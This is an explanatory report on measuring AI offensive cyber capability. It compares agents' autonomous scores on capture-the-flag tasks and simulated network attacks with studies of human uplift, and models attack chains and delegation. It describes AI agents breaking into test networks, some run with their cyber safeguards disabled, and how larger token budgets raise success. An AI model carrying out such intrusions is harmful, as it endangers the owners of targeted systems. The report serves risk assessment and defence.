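# What AI agents achieve alone in hacking tests, and what AI adds to human attackers

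## Autonomous scores and human uplift: what each one measures

AI models that write and run code can also use that skill to break into computer systems. Researchers study this risk in two main ways. One is to measure an AI agent's autonomous score, which is the number of hacking tasks it completes without human help. The other is to measure uplift, which is the difference in performance between people who use AI and similar people who work without it.

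*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial for the research organisation RAND from September 2025 to January 2026. People with AI chat assistants almost never finished the harder hacking challenges. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that an AI agent given the same challenges in April 2026 solved every one in under an hour.

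The trial and the retest measured different things, and would have done so even with the same model in both. Models had also improved between the two studies, which explains some of the gap in results. A reader might conclude from the trial alone that AI does little for an unskilled attacker, or from the retest alone that attackers no longer need skill.

### How an agent earns a score

An agent is an AI model that runs commands and tools itself, reads the output and acts on it. A chat assistant only answers in text, so the person has to type the commands, interpret the error messages and judge the advice, and can make a mistake at any step. The autonomous score, the share of test tasks an AI completes without a person's help, can therefore be measured only for agents. Uplift can be measured for both, because a beginner can ask a chat assistant questions or hand a whole task to an agent (delegation).

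Many of the test tasks are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), security puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden string of text called the flag. They are easy to mark because the agent either finds the flag or doesn't. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind gave 50 of these challenges to an agent running Gemini 2.0 Flash, with up to 30 commands for each. It solved 11, or 22 per cent. This score depends on the mix of tasks. The agent solved four of the eight easy challenges and one of the twelve hard ones, so it would have scored higher on a set with more easy challenges.

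*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, by the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI companies, lists other weaknesses of CTFs. Testers tell the agent exactly what to look for, whereas real attackers face more ambiguity. Published solutions may be in the model's training data. Developers also give their agents different tools, which makes it hard to compare scores across companies.

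A cyber range is a more realistic test. It is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks, where an agent has to find its way from machine to machine. The UK's AI Security Institute (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range in every completed run. The models had no human help, and the designers had not deliberately left a way in. Thesis9 (2026), in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

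That is the highest possible autonomous score, but it is for one set-up. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and, according to Thesis9, a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

A range tests the attack chain, which a single puzzle usually doesn't. The attack chain is a series of steps that must all succeed for an attack to reach its goal. Rodriguez and colleagues use a standard version with seven stages. The attacker studies the target, prepares a means of attack, delivers it, triggers the flaw, installs something that will last, opens a channel for controlling it from outside, and finally carries out the goal, such as copying files. The bottleneck step, where an attacker most often fails or spends the most time, varies with the attacker. A beginner may never manage to trigger the flaw, while a professional may do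 that in minutes but spend weeks studying the target.

### Uplift as a subtraction

In its simplest form uplift is the difference between two success rates:

success uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI, for the same kind of person on the same task

Suppose that 20 out of 100 beginners break into a practice machine using a search engine and the usual free tools, and that 35 out of 100 similar beginners do so when they also have an AI. The success uplift is 15 percentage points. This calculation doesn't use the AI's autonomous score. Uplift can also be zero or negative, because bad advice wastes time and can lead people to try the wrong approach.

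The rate without AI is the baseline, and it must be measured as carefully as the rate with AI. An attacker without AI still has search engines, tutorials and many attack tools that other people wrote, so a fair control group (the participants who work without AI) must have them too. In Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), volunteers spent one hour with a search engine and then a second hour with both a search engine and the company's Llama 3 model. If Meta had withheld the search engine in the first hour, it would have credited Llama with providing facts that anyone could have looked up.

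Existing attack tools matter at least as much. Sperisen and colleagues point out that, until recently, unskilled attackers could exploit a known flaw only if a better programmer had already written the code. An AI that can write such code adds little when the code is already freely available, because a beginner's baseline is then fairly high. The same AI may add a great deal when nobody has published the code and the baseline is close to zero, though its autonomous score could be identical in both cases.

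The baseline also limits how much AI can raise a person's success rate. Someone who succeeds 95 times in 100 without AI can gain at most five percentage points, however good the AI is. If researchers measure only success rates, they will therefore tend to find small gains among experts on tasks they already do well. They have to look at time and cost to see what experts gain on those tasks.

A harder question is whether the baseline should include some AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) starts from a world where attackers use little or no AI and estimates how much AI changes the risk. That is a sensible way to measure AI's total effect, but it is less useful for finding out what a new model adds for attackers who already have last year's. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that many official definitions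 of dangerous capability refer to increases in human ability without specifying whether the human in the comparison already has AI help. It also warns that people in control groups may use AI when they aren't supposed to, which raises the baseline and shrinks the measured uplift even though the AI is as useful as before.

Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, RAND researchers use it for any improvement in human performance that comes from access to AI, while the AI Security Institute uses it only for help that bad actors might get with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, which is a difference between two scores and doesn't involve a person.

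### More success, or more attacks

Success uplift covers only one way AI can help attackers. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish "capability uplift", which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from "throughput uplift", which makes attacks faster and more numerous. Capability uplift appears in a trial as a higher chance of success. Throughput uplift appears as less time or money per attack, or as more targets per operator. AI can greatly increase a person's throughput without enabling them to do anything new.

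Recent attacks in Britain seem to fit that description. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reported a statement by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, about attackers who had turned automated security-testing software against real organisations. The agency said that the flaws were old and that the AI agents ran ordinary tools, which gave attackers no new abilities. AI made the attacks faster and cheaper. The uplift might be close to nothing when measured as success on a single target by someone who already knows the tools, but it could be very large when measured in targets per week.

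### Who the person is

An uplift figure applies only to the kind of person tested, so each one needs a description of the participants. A novice has no security skills. A technical participant has computing skills and sometimes a little security background, but does not specialize in attacks. An expert does offensive security work professionally or at an equivalent level.

Studies define novices and experts differently. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* split 62 Meta employees into 31 experts and 31 "novices" based on what they reported about themselves. The criteria for experts included professional hacking certificates and paid work legally attacking clients' systems to test their defences. But even the novices had to be familiar with a Linux terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer, so findings about them don't carry over to someone who has never opened one.

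Autonomous tests also use skill labels, but there they describe how hard a task is. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* groups cyber tasks under four headings: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. Completing an expert-level task is evidence of what an agent can do alone, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have helped a human expert.

### The four combinations

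A score can be high or low, and so can the uplift, and all four pairings occur in ordinary life.

| | High uplift | Low uplift |
|---|---|---|
| High autonomous score | A translation app, for a tourist who speaks none of the language | The same app, for a native speaker |
| Low autonomous score | A satnav, which cannot drive, for a stranger crossing the city | A phrasebook for the wrong country |

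The translation app appears twice because its value depends on who uses it, even though its ability stays the same. This is also true of hacking agents. A beginner who delegates a task to a strong agent may go from no chance of success to a good one. The same agent adds little to the chances of a specialist who would have succeeded anyway, or of a beginner who could have hacked the target with a free tool.

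An AI that scores low alone but helps human attackers is the easiest case to overlook, because a low score looks reassuring. The Gemini agent that solved 22 per cent of its challenges was a poor hacker by itself, but Rodriguez and colleagues judged that AI of that period could make attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale. They had also examined more than 12,000 cases in which people had tried to use AI in cyberattacks, often for tasks such as researching a target, fixing a script or making a fraudulent email more convincing. These tasks wouldn't count in an autonomous test of whole attacks, because none of them completes an attack. The records show that attackers wanted the help, but not how much they gained from it. To measure that, someone would have to compare the same work done with and without AI.

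### Who needs which number

A company deciding whether to release a model has reason to want both autonomous scores and uplift studies. The Frontier Model Forum reports that its members' safety policies mostly focus on two risks: significant help to non-experts, which uplift studies measure, and attacks that an AI carries out from start to finish, which autonomous scores measure. The autonomous score is usually available first, since recruiting and testing human participants can take months. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker from the AI Security Institute said the institute committed early to automated tests, partly because it often has only a short window with a new model before release. A score obtained with safeguards off also helps the developer estimate what a user might get out of the model if the safeguards failed. But it doesn't measure the baseline, which is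 how much of this an attacker could already get elsewhere, including from a competitor's model.

Someone who defends a hospital or a water company instead needs to know how many attacks to expect and what kind, so throughput uplift matters a great deal. Suppose 1,000 attackers each try 10 targets a month and succeed 2 per cent of the time, causing 200 break-ins a month. If AI lets each of them try 20 targets, break-ins rise to 400 a month without any of the attackers becoming more skilled. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC says AI tools will almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws, and so increase the volume of attacks on systems that lack the latest security fixes.

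An autonomous score is a poor substitute for such an estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues note that defenders can't work out what to buy or which procedures to change from a high mark on one type of CTF. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, add that risk depends on what a tool can do, whether attackers adopt it, and how much damage they can do with it. Still, defenders act on scores, and they probably should. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. That is a reasonable response to an early warning, even though the test involved no attackers who could be counted.

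A government worried about a rival state's hackers needs to know how much AI helps experts, but company policies cover this least. The Frontier Model Forum found that they generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may get less immediate value from AI but could do the most harm. Trials with beginners are of little help, because specialists start from a much higher baseline and have different bottlenecks. The think tank CNAS (2025) gave two reasons why specialists could still gain a lot. First, running the most capable AI is becoming more expensive, which favours well-funded attackers who can pick a few valuable targets over defenders who must protect everything. Second, automating the whole attack chain could speed up operations from human to machine pace.

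Autonomous scores are relevant to the second of these. If an agent can take over a test network alone, a state that has the agent can attack more networks than it has specialists for, as long as the real networks resemble the test and the defenders don't notice.

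## Why a score and an uplift can differ: a step-by-step model

A simple model of an attack, with made-up probabilities, illustrates how a weak agent can help one person a lot while a strong agent adds nothing for another. The attack has five steps: choose a target, find a flaw in its systems, use the flaw to get in, reach the machine that holds the valuable data, and turn the data into money. The attacker gets one try at each step and must succeed at all five. The steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at the next, so the chance of completing the attack is the five chances multiplied together.

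### A weak agent and a novice

Suppose an agent has a 0.9 chance of success at each of three technical steps (finding the flaw, getting in and reaching the data) and a 0.2 chance at each of two other steps (choosing targets and making money). Working alone, it completes all five steps with probability 0.9³ × 0.2², or 2.9 per cent.

A novice has the opposite strengths, with a 0.1 probability of completing each of the three technical steps and 0.8 for each of the other two. Alone, the novice completes all five with probability 0.1³ × 0.8², which is 0.06 per cent, or about once in 1,600 attempts.

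If whoever is better at each step takes it, the pair succeeds with probability 0.9³ × 0.8², or 47 per cent. Neither could reach 3 per cent alone. The novice's success uplift is about 47 percentage points, roughly sixteen times the agent's own score.

The jump is so large because the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step, so a single weak step keeps it low. If the agent takes over one of the novice's three technical steps, the novice's chance rises from 0.06 to 0.6 per cent. With two it reaches about 5 per cent, and with all three, 47 per cent. Each replacement multiplies the chance by nine, so nearly all of the gain in percentage points comes from the last one. An AI that helps with most of an attack may therefore cause no visible rise in completed attacks until it also helps with the remaining weak step.

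*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a laboratory trial. It gave 153 novices eight weeks to work through a series of laboratory tasks. About half had AI chat assistants and the internet, and the rest had only the internet. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, yet 5.2 per cent of it finished the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of the control group. The assistants gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often got the details wrong in a design task, which is consistent with a bottleneck that the AI did not remove. But only four people in the AI group and five in the control group finished, far too few to rule out a real benefit.

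### A strong agent, a novice and an expert

A stronger agent, with a 0.9 chance of success at every step, completes the chain alone 59 per cent of the time. A novice who delegates the whole attack to it raises their chance of success by 59 percentage points.

The autonomous score has risen twentyfold, from 2.9 per cent with the weak agent to 59 per cent with the strong one. But a novice who divided the work well could already reach 47 per cent with the weak agent, so the best result a novice can get has risen by only 12 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the autonomous score would miss that most of the danger already existed with the weak agent.

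An expert with a 0.95 chance of success at each step succeeds 77 per cent of the time alone. The expert is better than the strong agent at every step, so if the better performer takes each step, the expert does them all and gains nothing from the agent. The same agent, with the same score, raises another person's success rate by 59 percentage points.

| Who carries out the steps | Chance at each technical step | Chance at each other step | Whole chain |
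|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent alone | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.9% |
| Novice alone | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.06% |
| Novice and weak agent, better performer at each step | 0.9 | 0.8 | 47% |
| Strong agent alone, or a novice who delegates to it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 59% |
| Expert alone | 0.95 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Expert and strong agent, both trying each step | 0.995 | 0.995 | 97.5% |

In the last row, the expert and the agent can both attempt every step, instead of each step getting only one try. A step then fails only if both of them fail, which happens once in 200 times (0.05 × 0.1) if their failures are independent. The pair completes the chain about 97.5 per cent of the time, 20 points more than the expert alone, even though the agent is worse than the expert at every step.

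Some of this gain comes from having a second try at each step, which doesn't require AI. An expert who got two independent tries at each step would reach 98.8 per cent without any help. But a person's second try is rarely independent of the first, because someone who didn't think of the right approach the first time may well not think of it the second time. An agent is useful here to the extent that it gets stuck on different things. If the agent failed at half of the steps where the expert had failed, instead of one in ten, the pair would reach only 88 per cent. If it always failed where the expert did, they would reach 77 per cent, the same as the expert alone. A second try also helps only if somebody notices that the first one failed and the target allows another. In a guarded network, the first failure may raise the alarm.

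People who see an AI's answer before giving their own are not independent of it either. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment with questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. The participants adopted wrong answers more often than not. An expert who reads the agent's plan first may repeat the agent's mistakes.

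### Do steps really fail independently?

A common way to model a long task is to multiply together the chances of success at each step. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. The agent's chance of success would then halve each time the task's length increased by a fixed amount, the half-life. An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 20 minutes.

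Some agents do much better on long tasks than multiplying their success rates on single segments would predict. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built from chains of requests to software services, an agent running GPT-5.5 completed single segments 94.9 per cent of the time. If the segments were independent, it would have completed about 35 per cent of chains of 20, but it completed 72.7 per cent. Part of the gap arises because a chain could pass without passing every intermediate check required of the single segments. This way of marking is arguably closer to a real attack, where only the result counts.

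Dependence between steps can also lower the chance of success. An agent that is 99 per cent reliable at each step should have less than a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without error, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The paper treats this figure only as a baseline because agents can recover from errors and one error can lead to another. One coding agent built on GPT-4, a much older model, eventually got its edits to work 90.5 per cent of the time, but only 57.2 per cent of the time after an edit had failed. Similarly, an error during an attack might make further errors more likely.

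Researchers haven't settled whether the risk generally rises or falls as a task goes on. Ord has changed his mind and now thinks it falls. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual data, which plot an agent's success rate against the length of many different tasks, can't show this. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, and each has its own constant risk. The short tasks an agent fails will mostly be hard, and the long tasks it completes will mostly be easy, so the overall risk seems to fall with length even though it doesn't fall within any task.

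Running the same task repeatedly gives more information because it shows how much failures cluster in particular tasks. Zhao used this approach on records from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. For five leading models in an older set of records, the results were evidence against the risk of failure staying level or falling, on average, as a task goes on. In a newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Both results rely on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer.

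So the order of the five-step model's results is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. An agent that can spot a failed step and try again will succeed more often than the predicted 59 per cent, while one that builds on its own mistakes will succeed less often. In both cases, a bottleneck still limits the overall success rate, as long as the attack can't succeed without that step.

### The delegation floor

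A novice who hands everything to the strong agent needs no hacking skill, which suggests a general rule. A person who can start the agent, isn't refused, and can recognise success should do at least as well as the agent does alone:

success rate with AI ≥ autonomous score

Subtracting what the person could do without AI gives a minimum for the uplift, the delegation floor:

success uplift ≥ autonomous score − success rate without AI

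For the novice with the strong agent, the floor is 59 points. For the expert it is 59 − 77 = −18, which is no use as a guarantee because the expert can ignore the agent for an uplift of zero. For the novice with the weak agent, the floor is under 3 points, but a good division of labour gave an uplift of 47. A high score therefore guarantees a large uplift for people who start near zero, but an agent with a low score can still give a large uplift.

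This also helps explain why evidence about novices and agents went out of date so quickly. With a chat assistant, a person still has to carry out the steps, so even a very capable model provides no delegation floor. Once the same person has a strong agent, its autonomous score is direct evidence of what they can do.

Each of these conditions can fail, however. An ordinary user works with the model's safeguards on and may get a refusal halfway through. The user may also lack the tools and computing budget that the agent had in the test. Recognising success is easy in a capture-the-flag challenge, but in a company's network the novice might have to tell a real customer database from a worthless test copy, or an agent's accurate report from a mistaken one.

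A person may also fail to get the agent to do all it can. If a novice gets the strong agent to work at its full ability only 30 per cent of the time, and otherwise gets nothing from it, the success rate drops from 59 to 18 per cent. That is less than half of the 47 per cent that a well-organised novice could reach with the weak agent. Poor prompting has also held back some contestants in a live hacking contest.

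Delegating to an agent gives a novice fewer chances to miscommunicate. A novice who communicates well with an AI four times out of five might need to do so only once with an agent, at the start, which gives a 47 per cent chance of completing the chain (0.8 × 59 per cent). With an equally capable chat assistant, a novice who relies on it throughout has to communicate well at all five steps. The chance of success at each step is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, and the chance of completing the chain is 19 per cent.

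### Why saving time on one part saves less on the whole

Even if the agent doesn't make the expert more likely to succeed, it may still save time. Suppose an attack takes an expert ten days, and an agent can do three days of that work ten times faster. Those three days shrink to 0.3 days, and the other seven stay the same. The whole attack then takes 7.3 days, which is only 1.37 times faster.

Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who worked on the design of large computers. If *f* is the share of the work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets:

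overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Even an agent that did its share instantly would leave seven days of work, a speed-up of 1.43. The unassisted part limits the speed-up, so making the agent faster eventually makes little difference. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) works through a similar case from chip design, where making a fifth of the work 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times faster. It adds that real projects aren't strictly sequential. Some work can overlap, and an agent that writes the code may also help to specify and check it, which would increase *f*.

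An attacker can also raise *f* by choosing different work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the same law to people working with AI, notes that agents can be used to get through more routine problems in the same time. If an operator switches from the difficult target to ones where an agent can do 95 per cent of the job at ten times the speed, each attack is about 6.9 times faster. If the operator can also start the next attack while the agent is still working on the last, only the human 5 per cent limits the pace, and one person can handle up to 20 times as many targets. So throughput uplift should be largest for repetitive attacks on poorly defended systems, and much smaller for a long operation against one well-guarded target.

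The time a step takes also affects who should do it. Suppose the three days of work that the expert can hand to the agent all belong to one step. Handing over that step lowers its chance of success from 0.95 to 0.9, and the whole attack's chance from 77 to 73 per cent, but it also shortens each attack from ten days to 7.3. Over 100 days of work, the expert completes about 10 successful attacks instead of 7.7, assuming that failed attacks take as long as successful ones. An expert who can tolerate failed attacks should therefore give this step to the agent, even though the agent is less likely to succeed at it.

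Passing work back and forth takes effort, which is another reason to delegate more of it to AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) presents an economic model of a firm that can give AI a whole run of neighbouring steps. In the model, the firm can benefit from including steps that a person would do better, because of the savings from keeping the run together. The paper's data on existing automation fit this, since AI is more likely to carry out a step when it also carries out the steps on either side. For the same reason, a hacker who isn't a novice may still delegate most of an attack to a good agent.

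### How people and AI perform together in practice

The model assumes that a person and an AI divide their work perfectly. In hundreds of experiments outside security, such pairs have on average fallen short of this.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

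The first of those comparisons measures uplift, which was clearly positive. The second tests whether pairs do at least as well as their stronger member, and on average they didn't. When the AI was better alone, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54, which breaks the delegation floor. When the person was better alone, the pair beat the person by 0.46. That looks more like the expert who uses the agent as a second try than the expert who ignores it.

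One set of experiments in the review shows both outcomes. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times. If that is right, novices are the least likely to reach the delegation floor when they add their own input.

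Most of those studies used older AI systems that offered a prediction for a person to accept or reject. The same researchers later repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers and shows much the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but trailed the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. Pairs did better when they divided the work into parts, as the five-step model would predict. That finding is exploratory, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

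How well this carries over to hacking depends partly on feedback. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 2024 collection and found that only 10 of its 74 papers had conditions in which people learned whether their answers were right. Human–AI pairs seemed to do better in those conditions, by about 0.34, although the uncertainty range just includes zero. Hackers often get such feedback immediately, since a login either works or doesn't. This is a reason to expect people and AI to work together somewhat better in hacking than in the average experiment, at least on steps where failure is obvious.

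Some human-AI teams outperform both the humans and the agents working alone, as Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found in *AI, Take the Wheel*. They paired 23 expert humans with 16 AI agents in a competitive quiz, where the humans could let an agent answer by itself or look at its suggestion first. The humans still missed correct suggestions 3.9 per cent of the time and followed misleading ones 1.7 per cent of the time. They were experts and could decide on each question whether to delegate, which is close to the best case in the model.

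Members of the public with a medical question are closer to the novice hacker. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, asked 600 people without medical training how urgently someone with certain symptoms needed care. The participants then read advice from ChatGPT or a symptom checker, an app made for this purpose, and answered again. The symptom checker raised its users' accuracy from 53.2 to 64.5 per cent. It had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70 per cent) by itself, so its users finished about six points below the floor.

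ChatGPT's advice made no difference to accuracy, which was 54.8 per cent before people read it and 54.2 per cent after. The researchers wrote the question themselves and showed everyone the answer, so bad prompting by the participants can't be the reason. People who changed their minds after reading the advice mostly chose more urgent care, and they recognised fewer of the cases that needed no doctor. The advice may have been too cautious. The trial took place in March 2024, so it is weak evidence about current chatbots. Nobody could ask a follow-up question, so it also doesn't measure what a conversation might have added.

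The closest match to the step-by-step model comes from computer-based biology, where one study measured novices alone, novices with AI, and AI alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems, and they worked for up to 13 hours on the longest. With AI models from 2025, their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On one set, about handling human pathogens, novices scored 10 per cent without AI and 41 per cent with it, which is almost exactly the delegation floor, because the models alone also averaged 41 per cent.

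On other sets the novices got much less out of the models. In a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49 per cent alone and the assisted novices 25. In a test of practical research skills, the figures were 61 and 42. This suggests that the novices captured between half and 70 per cent of the best model's performance, though the comparison is demanding because they couldn't have known in advance which model would do best. On one set of very hard short-answer questions, they beat even the best model, by 28 per cent to 21, but a few participants had found some of the questions online, which makes that result harder to trust.

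Zhang and colleagues also found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Most participants tried to check the models' answers. Checking is usually sensible, but someone who knows much less than the model has little knowledge to check its answers with, and may do best by leaving them unchanged.

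## Tests of agents working alone

A delegation floor is only as reliable as the autonomous score it is based on. The AI Security Institute (AISI) has published some of the most detailed scores, for single hacking puzzles and for attacks on whole simulated networks. None of these tests measures uplift, so readers have to infer uplift from the scores and how AISI obtained them.

### How a test works

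AISI's testers give an agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and a computer with relevant tools. The agent then works alone over many steps. Software called a scaffold passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output to the model.

Each run has a budget, usually counted in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. The run ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of tokens. An agent that runs out of tokens gets the same score however close it was to the goal.

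A program then marks the result. For a puzzle, it only has to check the flag. On a range, testers can also count the steps the agent completed, so an unfinished attack still earns partial credit.

The same agent can succeed in one run and fail in the next, so testers repeat the test. In one exercise, seven models made 122 runs on two ranges, an average of about nine per model on each range. The share of runs that succeed is the chance, *p*, that a single attempt works. An attacker who can try again cares more about the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the attempts are independent. An agent that succeeds in three runs out of ten would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, as long as the failures didn't alert anyone.

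The testers also choose the tools, write the instructions and connect the model to the target, work that a novice attacker would otherwise have to do. The score is therefore closer to what a novice could achieve with an agent that someone else had set up.

### Time horizons

AISI rates hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. It found that in 2023 models were completing apprentice-level tasks, meant for people with less than a year's experience. In 2025 they completed their first expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years or more.

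A time horizon is a finer measure. It is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that an agent can complete with a given probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, uses a probability of 80 per cent. AISI had timed experts on over a third of the self-contained hacking problems in its suite and used experts' estimates for the rest. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, which means it would succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, however long the model itself needed.

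In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model still gave a figure between 4.1 and 5.0. METR's figures for software engineering tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

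By then the suite had few hard tasks left. Only six would take an expert 8 hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the middle of 2026, gives two later estimates of the best models' horizon: roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The 14-hour estimate is uncertain because it is longer than any task in the suite in May. The 2-hour estimate seems low, since the models could solve nearly every 8-hour task with 2.5 million tokens. This is possibly because agents also fail some tasks that experts finish quickly, which would lower the fitted curve.

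A horizon gives a rough delegation floor for a novice. If someone has almost no chance of completing a 14-hour task alone, an agent that completes it 80 per cent of the time raises their chance of success by nearly 80 percentage points, as long as the floor's conditions hold. For an expert, the horizon only indicates which tasks might be worth handing over. The expert doesn't necessarily save 14 hours on each one, because somebody has to set up the agent, check its work and deal with the fifth of runs that fail.

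### What a bigger budget buys

The difference between 2 hours and 14 hours comes from the token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, had already found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. About 8 per cent of the tasks in AISI's suite needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million.

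The number of tokens an agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. According to AISI, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and testers can mistake a shortage of tokens for a lack of ability. Extra tokens help most in areas where an agent can check its own work, such as hacking.

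Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so progress looks faster when the budget is larger. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A trend that much steeper would turn a doubling every 4.7 months into one about every 3 months. Although newer models did better on average, they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite.

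A model may not have reached its limit even when its score stops rising as the budget grows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a cap on turns or a time-out can produce the same plateau.

### Attacks on simulated networks

A novice who can't improve an agent's tools or correct its mistakes can still pay for a longer run, so budgets matter for uplift. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* measured how much this helps on two AISI ranges. The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, and Cooling Tower simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery. The study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026.

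With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, while Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement.

None of the seven models finished either attack. The best run on the company network completed 22 of the 32 steps, but those steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The ten steps it missed would take an expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the ones it completed. These times are rough, since AISI later put the whole attack at about 20 hours. On the industrial range, the most recent models completed only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps on average.

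A novice who delegated the whole attack on the company to one of these agents would have ended up with an unfinished break-in, so the delegation floor for the full attack was zero. An expert could have continued from where the agent stopped and might have saved several hours.

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones. In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

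Both ranges were easy targets, however. The agent started with access to the network, which a real attacker first has to obtain. AISI, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, said the ranges also lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI said it couldn't be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. So the completions are evidence of a large uplift for novices who already have access to a small, weakly defended network, and of much less for anyone else.

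### Zero Energy

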